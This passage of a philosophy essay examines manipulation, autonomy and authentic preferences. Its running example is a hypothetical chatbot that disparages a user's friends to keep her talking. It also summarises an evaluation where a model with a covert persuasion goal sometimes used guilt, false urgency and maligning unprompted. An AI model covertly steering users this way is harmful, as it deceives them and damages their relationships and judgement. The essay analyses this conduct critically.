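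One response is to attribute an intention to the system. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests basing this on the goals of the designer, the product or the user, or on the system's foreseeable effects. The developer of Ada's chatbot was aiming for conversation. Foreseeable effects would cover her case if the developer could have predicted what the chatbot would do to her friendships, but that would make it a test of negligence rather than intention.

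Carroll and colleagues instead ask whether we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They say this implies nothing about whether it has a mind. On one proposal they discuss, a system intends an action if it performed the action, had an alternative, and expected the action to serve its goals at least as well as any alternative. To check this, researchers would need to know the system's expectations and goals, which are hard to determine for a language model. But a definition that ignored intent would count a system as manipulative even if it did something covert and harmful only once, while trying actions at random.

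That may matter to an engineer, because a system that plans to manipulate people will probably do it again. It matters much less to Ada's friends, who want to know how far to trust her approval, because the remarks would have had the same effect on her whether they came from a plan, a training reward or a fluke.

Part of Yaffe's account does apply to such systems, because he allows that tracking can occur without intention. If Ada's chatbot keeps adjusting to whatever prolongs the conversation, then when she says something kind about a friend, it may respond with more of the remarks that kept her talking before. That would make it harder for her to gradually return to her friends, even if nobody at the company wanted her to lose them.

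### Covertness, harm and indifference to reasons

Carroll and colleagues found four features in earlier definitions of manipulation: intent, incentives, covertness and harm. A system has an incentive to influence people in some way if doing so increases its reward in training. Such an incentive is a reason to look for manipulation but does not show that there is any. For example, a program that chooses maths exercises for pupils has an incentive to change their beliefs about maths, and it would be useless otherwise.

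Carroll and colleagues think covertness is probably necessary. In their view, an influence that someone knows about is persuasion if she accepts it and coercion if she does not. (Covert influence is also central to Colburn's account of adaptive preferences.) Covertness fits history (b) quite well, because Ada never noticed the pattern. But people are unaware of many things about the systems they use, such as how developers trained them, and it is hard to say which kind of ignorance makes an influence covert.

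Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, rejects the idea that manipulation must be hidden. In one example, a digital health assistant looks at a user's recent purchases and tells her that she should be ashamed for ordering a meal. She may see what the assistant is doing and still feel ashamed. Klenk instead proposes a criterion he calls indifference, under which an influence is manipulative when it aims at an effect without aiming to reveal reasons to the person. The assistant's message meets this criterion if the system would send it whenever shame works, even when the user has nothing to be ashamed of. The criterion may be too broad. Klenk mentions dressing up for a job interview as an influence that does not seem manipulative, but a candidate who wears a good suit is not obviously trying to reveal a reason to the interviewer.

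Harm is the hardest of the four features to use. A natural definition compares how someone fares with how she would have fared without the influence. To apply this to a recommender system, we have to decide whether to compare it with a rival platform, a random selection or no platform at all, and then work out what she would have watched instead. We also have to decide which changes in her are bad, and people disagree about that for political as well as personal reasons. And an influence can make someone's approval less reliable as evidence without leaving her worse off, as when the storm makes Natalie love sailing and she happens to have a wonderful time.

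Definitions from 2026 put more emphasis on how an influence works than on who intended it. According to *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), manipulation exploits vulnerabilities in how people make judgments, and often does so covertly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) contrasts manipulation, which works without a person's full awareness or understanding, with rational persuasion, which uses honest arguments so that people "authentically endorse their new beliefs". That contrast is a reasonable rough guide for policy, but using authentic endorsement to define manipulation would be circular for a philosopher who wants to explain authentic endorsement by the absence of manipulation.

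### Measuring manipulation by a chatbot

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes process harm from outcome harm. Manipulation causes process harm whenever it bypasses or undermines someone's ability to reason, even if it fails to persuade her. It causes outcome harm only if it changes her beliefs or behaviour to her disadvantage.

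The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro model in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants discussed public policy, investments or health supplements with the model or read information cards. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy, and instructed it to use particular manipulative cues. In another, they gave it the covert goal without instructing it to use such cues, and told it not to deceive anyone.

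A second language model then searched the public-policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false promises, false urgency and attempts to malign other people. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies when the first model was told to use them and in 8.8% when it had only the covert goal. The first model therefore sometimes used manipulative cues without being told to, though the researchers had given it a side to argue for. The frequency of cues was also a poor guide to their effect, since participants' views on policy did not change significantly more often when the model was told to use them.

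This method would probably catch some of the remarks in Ada's logs as attempts to malign her friends. But it scores each reply separately, and a single reply that calls a tiresome friend draining might be fair comment. The logs as a whole show the problem more clearly, because the chatbot described every friend that way no matter what Ada had told it. She heard each remark and could have disputed it, so the chatbot did not bypass her capacities as completely as the storm bypassed Natalie's. But it did bypass her judgement in one respect, because she had no chance to assess the fact she most needed to know, that the remarks did not depend on what her friends were like. Klenk's criterion leads to the same conclusion and does not require anyone to have had a plan.

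However, a faulty attitude does not show that someone was manipulated. *Autonomy, Evidence-Responsiveness, and the Ethics of Influence*, by Niker, Felsen and colleagues, discusses Pat, a 70-year-old who believes that children flourish only if their parents are married. He cannot reconsider this belief, even though his own grandchildren are flourishing and their parents never married. Pat formed the belief fifty years ago without problematic interference. He now responds to evidence about families as badly as a victim of indoctrination might, so an observer who examined only his present attitudes could easily misjudge how he came to have them.

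### The European Union's rule

As Akbulut and colleagues describe it, the ban on manipulation in Article 5 of the European Union's 2024 AI Act covers AI practices that influence people subliminally or take advantage of their weaknesses, but only where significant harm results or is likely. If an AI system sent Carl his subliminal snack messages, it would probably not break this rule, because an occasional extra snack does him little harm. Ada's case would depend on whether the chatbot exploited a vulnerability of hers and whether losing touch with her friends is harmful enough.

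A high threshold makes sense for a ban, since a law against every influence that bypasses someone's judgement would cover much ordinary advertising. But that threshold makes the law a poor guide to whether someone's approval is reliable. Akbulut and colleagues give a practical reason for looking at process as well. Before a model's release, developers can observe its behaviour much more reliably than its effects on the public.

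### AI systems that endorse their own values

Developers can also train an AI system to approve of the values they give it. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a hypothetical company, OpenMind, that trains an AI named Emma and erases any belief of hers that conflicts with the company's goals, such as the belief that it would be wrong for humans to dominate AI systems. The paper calls this "wrongful brainwashing". If Emma already had values and could assess them, she resembles Sally. If training gave her her first values, she is more like Ernie, and there was nothing to bypass. In both cases, her endorsement is weak evidence that the values are good ones or good for her, because the same methods could have produced endorsement of very different values. It is better evidence that the training worked, at least on what she says. OpenMind would learn more if Emma objected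 to one of her values despite training that rewarded approval, though even an objection could be a by-product of the training.

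## The case for judging present attitudes alone

A theory that ignores history doesn't need a definition of manipulation. Ada's approval counts the same whatever the chatbot did, and whether or not anyone intended it, because all that matters is how her attitudes fit together now. Frankfurt defended this position for decades, even when critics raised cases of manipulated agents.

In *The Importance of What We Care About* (1988), Harry Frankfurt held that a person who identifies with the springs of his actions takes responsibility for those actions, and that what caused him to identify with them is irrelevant. In a passage from the same book that De Marco and Cyr quote, he also denies that how autonomous a choice is depends on the origin of the conditions that led to it.

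By 2002 Frankfurt required that the person be wholeheartedly behind the desire and that the desire be fairly well integrated with the rest of his mind. If both conditions hold, he wrote in a passage that Mele quotes, "it really does not matter how he got that way". The second condition excludes some implanted desires. If a hypnotist makes a shy man want to bark at strangers, Frankfurt could say the desire is not the man's own because it fits nothing else in him. But if a manipulator supplies a whole new character, there is no such mismatch, and Frankfurt accepted that the person is then responsible for what the new character leads him to do. His reason, quoted in Moore's *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply* (2024), was that circumstances beyond our control inevitably fashion all of us. Frankfurt thought it irrelevant whether those circumstances are natural forces or another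 person's designs. He added that we may treat someone with a bad character accordingly, unless he has that character against his will.

### Nobody chose their first values

Frankfurt's remark about circumstances points to a problem for historical theories. A strict historical condition might say that a value is authentic only if the person accepted it on the basis of values that were already authentic. Ann's devotion to philosophy may rest on a respect for learning, which may rest on something she absorbed at the dinner table when she was four. If we trace her values back far enough, we reach one that she did not accept on the basis of any authentic value. The same is true of everyone, so under this condition no one's values would be authentic.

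Mele rejects the principle that a person is responsible for an action only if he is responsible for some part of the state of mind that produced it. Newborn babies are responsible for nothing. If some of them grow into children who are responsible for something, then a child's first responsible action comes from a state of mind for which she is not responsible, and the principle is false. Mele's example of such an action is helping a playmate find his shoes. He suggests that a weaker principle may be true, on which such a child lacks full-blown responsibility.

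But if luck can supply the values on which a child responsibly acts, perhaps manipulators can too. Cyr argues in *Why History Matters for Moral Responsibility* that people who owe their characters entirely to luck can be responsible for what they do, since otherwise nobody could start being responsible. He sees no relevant difference between them and some manipulated agents, so he concludes that those agents are responsible too. He compares two small boys who have the same values and abilities, and who are not responsible for having those values. Tony is an ordinary child who is about to perform his first responsible action, while Anton has just been given his values by manipulators.

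Mele replies that Tony had some control over his values, because he could learn from the consequences of what he did and change his behaviour. Tony did not have enough control to be responsible for his values, but Anton had none. Mele also describes Mickey, a nice little boy. Manipulators give him a rascal's values overnight, and the next morning he gleefully does something unkind. It seems unfair to blame Mickey, even though he had never been responsible for anything before. McKenna disagrees about such cases. He thinks the values small children start with are "just dumb luck", and he has suggested that only the content of those values matters, since some values would impair a child's moral agency.

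A child may have some control over his values, but too little to be responsible for them. Cyr doubts that such weak control can affect his responsibility for acting on those values. Cyr may be right about blame, but weak control can still affect how much we should trust a preference. Tony likes sharing his toys partly because he tried grabbing them and found that nobody would play with him, whereas Anton likes whatever the manipulators chose.

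Ishtiyaque Haji and Stefaan Cuypers developed a fuller account of childhood in *Moral Responsibility, Authenticity, and Education* (2008). Mele reports that Haji distinguishes an initial childhood stage of moral agency from a later stage at which a person is a free agent. A small child cannot assess her first values, so it makes little sense to ask whether she did. Haji and Cuypers instead ask whether her education prepares her to judge for herself later. Parents who teach a girl to be honest, explain why and tolerate her objections are preparing her to revise what they taught, while guardians who teach another girl that doubt is a sin are not. Neither girl chose her values, but only the second has grounds to complain about how she acquired them.

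This answers the regress, because first values no longer have to come from earlier authentic ones. Its implications are less clear for the woman whose guardians raised her to revere the founder of a sect. If she could reason critically about the founder but has just never had cause to, her education seems to have prepared her adequately, whatever the founder designed it for.

### Professor Plum

Another argument extends the worry from childhood to causes in general. Pereboom devised it to show that nobody deserves praise or blame for anything if earlier events determine everything we do. In each of his four cases, Professor Plum decides to kill Ms White for selfish reasons, and he meets the conditions that leading compatibilists have offered as sufficient for free action. His decision comes from his own desires and character, and his higher-order attitudes support it. He would have responded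 to some good reasons not to kill her, and he can grasp moral reasons and control himself accordingly.

1. Neuroscientists who can alter Plum's brain from a distance press a button just before he starts to think about White. This makes his reasoning more selfish, and they know that he will therefore decide to kill her. He would not have done so otherwise.

2. Neuroscientists create Plum and program him from the start to reason selfishly much of the time. They never interfere again, but thirty years later this way of reasoning leads him to kill White.

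3. No neuroscientists are involved. Plum's family and community train him so rigorously that he grows up to reason in the same selfish way.

4. Plum has an ordinary upbringing in a world where the past and the laws of nature determine everything, including his selfish reasoning and his decision.

Pereboom judges that Plum is not responsible in the first case, and argues that no difference between neighbouring cases could explain why Plum would be responsible in one but not in the other. In the second case, the scientists intervene at a different time. The third replaces their programming with training, and the fourth replaces the training with ordinary causes. Pereboom concludes that Plum is not responsible in the fourth case either, and thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determine his decision. He doesn't think it matters that ordinary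 causes have no intentions, because Plum would seem no more responsible if a machine that had come into existence by chance did the scientists' work.

Defenders of the structural view reject Pereboom's conclusion but can use his reasoning. If manipulation defeats self-government, and it isn't relevantly different from ordinary causes, then ordinary causes defeat self-government too. Anyone who thinks ordinary people govern themselves would have to deny that manipulation defeats self-government or find a relevant difference.

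Several philosophers have looked for the difference in the first case. In an early version, the neuroscientists could produce Plum's every state from moment to moment, and critics objected that he was hardly an agent any more. Moore explains that Pereboom responded by introducing the single press of a button. *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)* argues that the button still leaves Plum without agency. It compares him with a person whose arm moves as he intended only because a neurophysiologist read his intention, decided to carry it out, and produced the matching nerve impulses. Even if the comparison is sound, Pereboom could begin with the second case, in which nobody intervenes in Plum's deliberation.

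The second case is a less secure starting point, though, because many people are less sure that Plum isn't responsible in it. It resembles the case of Ernie, whom a goddess designed before his birth. Pereboom, in *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, notes that philosophers who take the "soft line" hold some manipulated agents responsible and not others. A historical theorist can do this by asking in each case what chance Plum had to assess his selfishness. He had none before the button took effect. In the third case, the answer depends on whether his rigorous training left him able to question what it taught him. Haji and Cuypers ask the same question about education. In the fourth, he may have had many chances and wasted them.

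A case from De Marco and Cyr also casts doubt on Pereboom's explanation of the verdicts. Manipulators transform Paru overnight, much as they transformed Sally, but in Paru's world not everything is determined. Until the last moment, she might choose to kill one of the twins next door, whom she dislikes, choose to kill the other, or fall unconscious. She kills one of them. If Paru seems no more responsible than Sally, determinism cannot fully explain why manipulated agents seem to lack responsibility.

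### Starting from the ordinary case

McKenna accepts that there may be no relevant difference between the four cases, but works through them in reverse. Someone who has not made up her mind about determinism has no decisive reason to deny that Plum is responsible in the fourth case. If the cases do not differ in any relevant way, she has no decisive reason to deny it in the first case either. This is a "hard-line" reply because it requires her to give up, or at least suspend, the strong impression that the button excuses Plum. It does not establish that he is responsible, but McKenna thinks a stalemate is enough because Pereboom has the burden of proof.

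McKenna supports the reply with real people who change radically without foreseeing or controlling the change, as some new parents and religious converts report. We usually think a father's devotion to his baby is his own, even if it took him by surprise. Moore gives the example of a child whose character is shaped by watching helplessly as a parent dies slowly of cancer. We still hold her responsible for that character as an adult. These examples show that a person can own values whose causes she did not control. They are weaker evidence about Sally, because a new father usually keeps most of his old values and can use them to notice when his devotion is making him unfair to other people's children. The psychologists removed whatever Sally could have used to notice a similar problem in herself.

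Moore argues that the hard-line reply relies too much on how things seem to Plum. If a scientist stimulated Plum's brain so that he believed he was strolling along a beach when he was really in an operating chair, we would not say that his point of view was as good as ours. Moore thinks we should be equally unimpressed by Plum's sense of having decided freely to kill White. But the two illusions differ, because Plum really does want to kill White, whereas there is no beach. He is wrong about where the desire came from, and Frankfurt thinks that its origin does not matter.

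A second example of Moore's is more troubling for Frankfurt. A casting agent tells Jenni that she will get a part only if she sleeps with him. While she hesitates, he slips her a pill that slightly strengthens her desire for the job, and she agrees. She meets the structural conditions at that moment, but it does not seem that she freely consented. The agent's demand was already objectionable before he gave her the pill, so a plainer case is a salesman who drugs a customer to make her fall in love with a car. She may sign the contract wholeheartedly, and the car may suit her other tastes, but he could hardly hold her to the contract.

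Frankfurt's defenders could say that the salesman loses his right to the sale because he wronged the buyer, and that her desire for the car is still her own. But they would then need her history to decide who may rely on her desire, which is a large part of why we asked whether it was authentic. Similarly, the chatbot's developer cannot cite Ada's approval as proof that the chatbot is serving her well.

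### McKenna's defence of the structural view

In 2012 McKenna defended the structural view without relying on Plum. He supposes that Ann and the brainwashed Beth both act on values that they cannot shed at the moment but could still act against. He then adds Suzie, whom a god creates in an instant as a normal thirty-year-old, with a false memory of her father buying her a pony. A second Suzie grows from an embryo that the same god made, and after thirty ordinary years she is exactly like the first. Each Suzie spends a weekend working on an article instead of going to her beloved sister's wedding.

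If anyone is responsible for such a choice, the second Suzie is. McKenna finds it arbitrary to excuse the first merely because the causes that shaped her took an instant instead of thirty years. But Beth could match the first Suzie in every present respect. If Suzie is responsible for missing the wedding, it is hard to see why Beth would not be.

Mele's negative condition treats Beth and the first Suzie differently, because Beth has a bad history and the first Suzie has none. McKenna asks why the bad history should matter. One answer is that the brainwashers destroyed a character that Beth had worked to make. This does not cover a version of Ann who absorbed her obsessive parents' values without ever thinking about them. If brainwashers replaced those values, they would destroy nothing she had worked for, yet the intervention seems just as damaging to her freedom. McKenna suggests that she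 would lose the opportunity to shape her own values, even though she had never used it. But the first Suzie never had that opportunity. If that opportunity is what matters, the first Suzie is not responsible either, and the condition turns out to be positive.

A defender of the negative condition might reply that it is worse to have an opportunity taken away than never to have one. That is a good reason to condemn the brainwashers, but it does not obviously give Suzie more control over her life than Beth has. McKenna finds the opportunity requirement very appealing, but he worries that many ordinary people may fail it, because they have had little chance to assess the values they act on, or have had to assess them without knowing where their choices would lead.

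McKenna also tries to explain why Beth seems less responsible than she is. Ann is responsible for more than Beth, since Ann is also responsible for her character. We may also be reluctant to blame Beth for fear of overlooking how seriously the brainwashers wronged her. That reluctance may fade if we imagine dealing with her ourselves. Someone whose child Beth had just insulted might not find indignation out of place, and Talbert would agree. When manipulators reverse their work the next day, blame may be pointless but still have been deserved, just as it would be pointless to go on blaming an offender who had just fallen into a coma.

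The first two points also help explain why Beth's devotion to philosophy might be her own now, even though the dean had no right to produce it. The other two are about blame and do little to show that anyone should rely on her preferences. McKenna did not claim to have settled even the question of blame. He suspected that we may have two ideas of responsibility, one concerned with what a person is like and the other with whether she had a chance to make herself that way. He thought the first was more elegant but shallower, and admitted he could not explain why.

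### Living with an implanted value

Even if Beth's values are not her own at first, they may become hers later. Mele continues the story to a year after the brainwashing, when Beth has reflected on her implanted values and embraced them because they support what she always valued most, which the brainwashers left unchanged. Mele and Cyr agree that people can eventually become responsible for acting on implanted values. But Cyr asks why Beth has to wait, since she could embrace the values on the first day if embracing them is what counts.

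Cyr's own proposal, history-sensitive structuralism, is that a person's present state of mind determines whether she is responsible at all, and her history affects how responsible she is. Beth is responsible from the first morning, but less so than Ann, because she had less control over how she came to be as she is. Her responsibility increases as she reflects on her new values and reshapes them. Cyr compares this with our tendency to blame a film villain less, but still blame him, once we learn about his childhood. Cyr would likewise give partial credit to a despicable man who does a good deed just after a sudden religious conversion.

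Degrees of responsibility also help with small manipulations. A series of cases could run from the subliminal message that gives Carl an urge to snack to brainwashing as thorough as Beth's. Cyr thinks Mele's view may imply that responsibility disappears suddenly somewhere along the series, though he allows that Mele could introduce degrees too. Cyr's compromise is reasonable, but it concedes a good deal to the historical side. Someone deciding how much weight to give Beth's approval needs to know her degree of responsibility, and Cyr makes that depend on her past.

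Mele answers the question about breakfast by noting that Beth benefits from a year's experience of a life organised around hard philosophical work. During that year she has chances to be disappointed that she did not have on the first morning. The year would not help, though, if the brainwashers renewed her enthusiasm every month. There is also no fixed waiting period, because an evening or two might be enough to test an implanted taste for Handel, while testing a career takes years.

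For the same reason, using the chatbot for five years does not make Ada's approval more trustworthy if the chatbot disparaged her friends the whole time. But suppose the remarks stopped, she learned about them, and she saw her friends now and then over the following year. If she still preferred her quiet evenings, her approval would be nearly as trustworthy as if she had reached it through open discussion.

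A historical view can allow all this, because what happened after the manipulation is also part of a person's history. Mele's 2019 clauses apply only to very recent manipulation, and his 1995 condition stops applying if the person becomes able to shed the value. But if she never becomes able to, and neither of his exceptions covers her, the value still counts as inauthentic under the 1995 condition however much she has built on it, which seems too severe.

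### Sally after twenty years

In Mele's story, the psychologists restore Sally's kindness that night, but suppose they don't. On the structural view, her desire to kill George is her own on the first morning if she is wholehearted and her new values fit together. Frankfurt would accept this and hold her responsible for the murder.

The structural view also has an awkward implication about undoing the manipulation. If the psychologists repented at noon and secretly restored Sally's old values, then on this view they would be replacing authentic values for the second time in a day. A defender could say that the restoration is justified because it saves George's life, but not that the old values are more Sally's own than the implanted ones. The defender still couldn't say that if the psychologists had implanted a harmless passion for sailing, and there would be no George to save. A historical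 theorist can say that the restoration returns what the psychologists took from her.

Twenty years later, Sally's case is harder for the historical theorist. If her values are still not her own, she has spent two decades of adult life without guiding values of her own, and her real values are ones nobody has seen in her during that time. If they have become her own, the theorist has to explain how. Beth could judge her new values by something the brainwashers had left alone, but Sally has judged Chuck's values by those same values, so her approval of them is unsurprising.

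McKenna's idea of an opportunity gives the historical side its best explanation. Sally remembers being kind. In twenty years she has presumably met people who were grieving, and has had time to compare her life with the one she remembers. If she could have taken this in and changed, but did not, she has had a chance to shape her values that she lacked on the first morning. The twenty years make no difference if the psychologists left her unable to respond to any of it.

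The structural theorist needs no such explanation, but he has to say that Sally's values were already fully hers when she woke up, so the twenty years did not make them more her own. At most, she has become responsible for more things. If the psychologists came back now, and Sally had given up killing but kept the rest of Chuck's character, he and the historical theorist could still agree that the psychologists should ask her before changing anything. They would disagree about whether her refusal would have deserved the same respect on the first morning.

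## Preferences shaped by constraint and oppression

In history (c), Ada comes to prefer the chatbot, and to approve of preferring it, because her circumstances change, without anyone tampering with her mind or persuading her. Cases like hers are much more common than cases like Sally's or Beth's. Philosophers call her preference adaptive, meaning that it changed because other options were, or seemed, out of reach. Much of their work on adaptive preferences concerns people with far worse options than Ada's, especially women who approve of arrangements that harm them.

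### Sour grapes and character planning

The standard example of a preference shaped by constraint comes from Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983). A fox wants some grapes, finds he cannot reach them, and decides they are sour. As Colburn explains, Elster objected that the fox's preference changed because he believed the grapes were unavailable, not because of anything about the grapes themselves.

Elster objected to only some adjustments to circumstances. He contrasted the fox with people who engage in character planning, who recognise that their options are limited and deliberately shape their wants to fit. A runner with a ruined knee might take up swimming and work at enjoying it. Elster noticed that the fox devalues what he cannot have, while a planner usually learns to value what she can have more highly. The fox is also likely to lose more of his old desire than he needs to. But these are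 only tendencies, and Elster needed a firm distinction, because he thought character planning was good for autonomy and sour grapes were bad for it.

Colburn rejects three ways Elster distinguishes adaptation from planning. Elster called adaptation a purely causal process, but the runner's efforts to enjoy swimming are causes too. He also said that adaptation happens without the person's awareness, but hardly anyone consciously cultivates an appetite for dinner or a wish to go to bed, and there is nothing wrong with those desires. Finally, he suggested that second-order attitudes shape a planner's preferences, whereas mere drives shape the fox's. Colburn replies that someone who is always very hungry might deliberately learn to like cheap food so that she can eat more of it, which is planning motivated by a first-order desire.

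### The wife and the dishes

An example Marilyn Friedman published in 1986 is a stronger objection to this last suggestion. As Colburn tells it, a woman's upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband to an oppressive degree. She has a strong first-order preference not to wash the dishes, and an equally strong second-order wish not to have such disobedient preferences. According to Frankfurt's early theory, she has sided with obedience, so her reluctance is an outside force, like the unwilling addict's craving. Friedman thinks the reverse may be true, and that the woman would be more autonomous if she left the dishes unwashed and tried to revise her wish to be obedient.

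Because an independent-minded woman has few options in a chauvinistic society, she may come to wish she were someone for whom those options are enough. Colburn adds that this wish could itself be a case of sour grapes. In one version of the story, the wish leads her to suppress her reluctance without noticing. Her attitudes then no longer conflict, and a structural theory would have to count the suppression as a gain in autonomy.

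The first-order preference isn't always the authentic one. A husband who has agreed to do half the housework might hate washing up and wish he didn't mind doing his share. His attitudes have the same structure as the wife's, but few people would say he'd be more himself if he left the dishes in the sink. One explanation is that he formed his second-order wish by thinking about fairness, while she acquired hers through training in submission. Another is that fairness is worth wanting and submission isn't, which would mean that authenticity depends on the content of the wish rather than its history.

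### Explanations that must stay hidden

Colburn refines Elster's idea that something happens without the person's awareness. Colburn holds that a preference is inauthentic if its explanation is covert, which requires three things.

1. Certain facts, together with general truths about matters such as psychology, make it inevitable that the person has the preference.
2. She does not believe all of those facts.
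3. The facts could not explain her preference if she did believe them.

The third condition allows for ordinary ignorance of where a preference came from. A man who wants to climb Ben Nevis may not know that the wish came from a photograph he saw a few days ago. There is nothing wrong with his wish, because he could find this out and still want to climb it. The fox, however, could not go on thinking the grapes are sour if he knew that he thought so only because they were out of reach.

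Colburn illustrates the conditions with a famous story, which the researcher behind it later admitted was fake. A New Jersey cinema flashes single frames of ice-cream advertising during a film, and in the interval people want ice cream. They suppose they want it because it is delicious. If they are told about the frames, some will lose the desire. Some will keep it for reasons of their own, so the frames will no longer explain it. Others will be unable to get rid of it but will disown it, and it will become an unwanted craving. Colburn allows that a few unusual people might learn the truth and go on wanting ice cream exactly as before, in which case their desire was authentic.

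This test can reject histories (b) and (c) for the same reason, without settling whether anyone intended to shape Ada's preference. In both, Ada says she stays in because her friends are draining, but the true explanation is the chatbot's remarks in one case and the journey home in the other. If she could not keep finding her friends draining once she saw this, her preference has a covert explanation in both cases.

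Colburn also says why hidden explanations matter. We give weight to people's preferences because we think their own view of what is important has some authority over how well their lives go. Normally, an observer who explains why a woman practises the piano will repeat her own reasons, such as that she loves the music. When the explanation is covert, the reasons she gives play no part in it. Colburn thinks historical theories leave this out. They list the kinds of past that a preference may have, but do not explain why its past should matter.

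In *Colburn on Covert Influences*, Bruckner (2011) replies that this argument fails to show that anything is wrong with covertly formed preferences. He distinguishes causal reasons, which explain how a preference came about, from justificatory reasons, which count in favour of it, and he suspects that Colburn's discussion depends on confusing the two. Someone in the cinema may be wrong about why she started wanting ice cream and still be right that it is cold and sweet and that she would enjoy it. Bruckner adds that what first caused a preference may differ from what now sustains it.

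Bruckner is right that a covertly formed preference can be good to satisfy. But the frames would have made people want the ice cream even if it had been dreadful, so their desire is no better as evidence of what is good for them than Beth's was on the first morning. Colburn wanted his test to identify preferences that do a person no good to satisfy, but it seems better at identifying preferences that, like these, are poor evidence of what is good for her.

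Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* (2009) argues that many preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational. His positive view relies on the person's own appraisal, and in 2011 he added that she must reflect on how the preference came about as well as on its content. That brings his view close to Christman's test, and it faces the same difficulty when whatever influenced the preference has also shaped the standards she uses to reflect on it.

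### Preferences shaped by injustice

Oppression often works openly. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, discusses a young woman in a very conservative society, where many women go hungry so that their husbands and sons can eat more than they need. She goes hungry too, and prefers to. She may know that she has this preference because of how her family raised her, and think that they raised her well. Then nothing is hidden from her, and her preference passes Colburn's test. It also passes Christman's and Frankfurt's, provided she approves of it wholeheartedly and would still do so after thinking about her upbringing. Enoch thinks these theories get the case backwards. If no part of her objects to going hungry, she is less autonomous, because the oppression goes that deep.

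Enoch first sets aside cases that only look adaptive. A teenager would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She finds she has too little talent for composing and chooses philosophy. If she would still choose music if she had the talent, her preferences have not changed, and she has taken the best option left. Her preference is adaptive only if she now ranks philosophy above composing. The same goes for a fox who still likes grapes but has learned that climbing for them would exhaust him. Ada's friends could find out which kind of case hers is by offering to meet at the end of her street. If she comes, she had only been avoiding the journey, but if she stays in with the chatbot, her preference has changed.

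Enoch thinks a truly adaptive preference is usually irrational in some way. The teenager who talks herself out of music does so because it hurts to want what she cannot have. That pain gives her a reason to stop wanting it, but it does not show that philosophy is the better career. Enoch compares this with accepting money to believe that the number of stars is even. But he does not think the irrationality makes the preference any less her own, and he notes that such a change can be an important means of survival for people living under oppression.

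In his view, a preference is less autonomous if injustice towards the person shaped it. The fox's indifference to the grapes is not less autonomous for this reason, because nobody wronged him. But if he had been entitled to the grapes and Aesop had taken them away for the story, his indifference would not be autonomous. Someone who acts on a preference she has only because others wronged her is not the author of her own life, because they are indirectly shaping it through what she wants.

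Enoch allows that autonomy comes in degrees. A preference is less autonomous the more serious the injustice was and the more it contributed to the preference. The preference may still be autonomous if something else would have produced it anyway. Injustice also undermines autonomy only if it shapes the preference in the right way. Suppose kidnappers lock someone in a room with a piano for years, and she comes to love playing. That love may be entirely her own, because the wrong done to her has little to do with why she enjoys the piano. Enoch admits that he cannot say exactly what the right way is. This leaves a gap like the one in Dworkin's procedural independence, though a smaller one, since we can often recognise an injustice without first deciding whether anyone's preferences are authentic.

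Enoch warns that his account becomes circular if the only injustice is the damage to the person's autonomy. In Ada's history (b), if the chatbot's remarks were wrong only because they made her preference inauthentic, he cannot use them to explain why it is inauthentic. He needs a separate wrong, and there probably is one, because the developer profited by secretly turning her against people she trusted the chatbot to discuss fairly. In history (c), nobody wronged her. Enoch accepts that autonomy can fail for reasons other than injustice, but he would find no fault with that preference unless some part of her rebels against it or it rests on a false belief.

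He applies the same reasoning to a man who wants very little because he has been poor. The man's modest wants are not fully autonomous if his poverty was unjust, but they may be if it was nobody's fault and he is at peace with them. This is hard to accept if the question is how well his wants indicate what would be good for him, because poverty caused by a drought can make someone expect too little just as effectively as poverty caused by a landlord.

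### Whether adaptation explains anything

Dorsey (2018), in *Adaptive Preferences Are a Red Herring*, argues that if the usual examples of adaptive preferences are problematic, it cannot be because they are adaptive. He takes no position on whether they are problematic. A runner who learns to love swimming has adapted, and so has a woman who learns to prefer going hungry as custom demands, but only the second case is disturbing. Explaining why requires something other than adaptation, such as the harm to her or the injustice of the custom. A girl who had wanted to go hungry for her brothers since before she knew of any alternative would never have adapted to anything, but her case would be no less disturbing.

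*The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences* (2021) replies that some adaptive preferences do involve a distinctive mistake, in which the person changes the meaning of the reasons behind her preference. The fox would make this mistake if he began to count whatever hangs too high as "sour". Some adaptive preferences may well involve this fault in reasoning, but on Enoch's view it need not make them any less autonomous.

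Dorsey's point does little to undermine Colburn or Enoch, because neither relies on adaptation alone. Colburn objects to the hidden explanation and Enoch to the injustice, so both can say that the runner's love of swimming is authentic. Dorsey's argument does count against anyone who would call a preference inauthentic just because it fits a person's circumstances suspiciously well.

Enoch uses a moral standard to judge whether a preference is autonomous, but he applies it to how others treated the person, not to what she wants. Some philosophers do put limits on content, and say that nobody can autonomously prefer, for instance, to starve for someone else's convenience. Enoch rejects such limits. Suppose someone wants something bad, and others use unjust means to make her want something good. Her new preference isn't fully hers, even though its content is fine. But if a woman gave her food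 to her husband out of love, in a society where nobody expected it of her, Enoch would see no failure of autonomy.

This also helps with the cases of the wife and the husband at the sink. If unjust treatment taught the husband to want to do his share, his wish would lack autonomy too, however fair the wish is. And the wife could have come to value obedience without being treated unjustly, as some people do when they enter a religious order in middle age after years of thought.

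### Living by one's commitments and having the final say

Enoch argues that when a preference fails one of these tests, it doesn't follow that other people may ignore it. That inference confuses two values that are both called autonomy. One is non-alienation, which is living by your own deep commitments. (Enoch's sense of the term depends less on a person's feelings than Christman's does.) The other is sovereignty, which is having the final say about a matter. A person can gain one while losing the other. If someone hides a weak-willed man's cigarettes, the man's life may fit his commitments better, but he has lost his say over whether to smoke.

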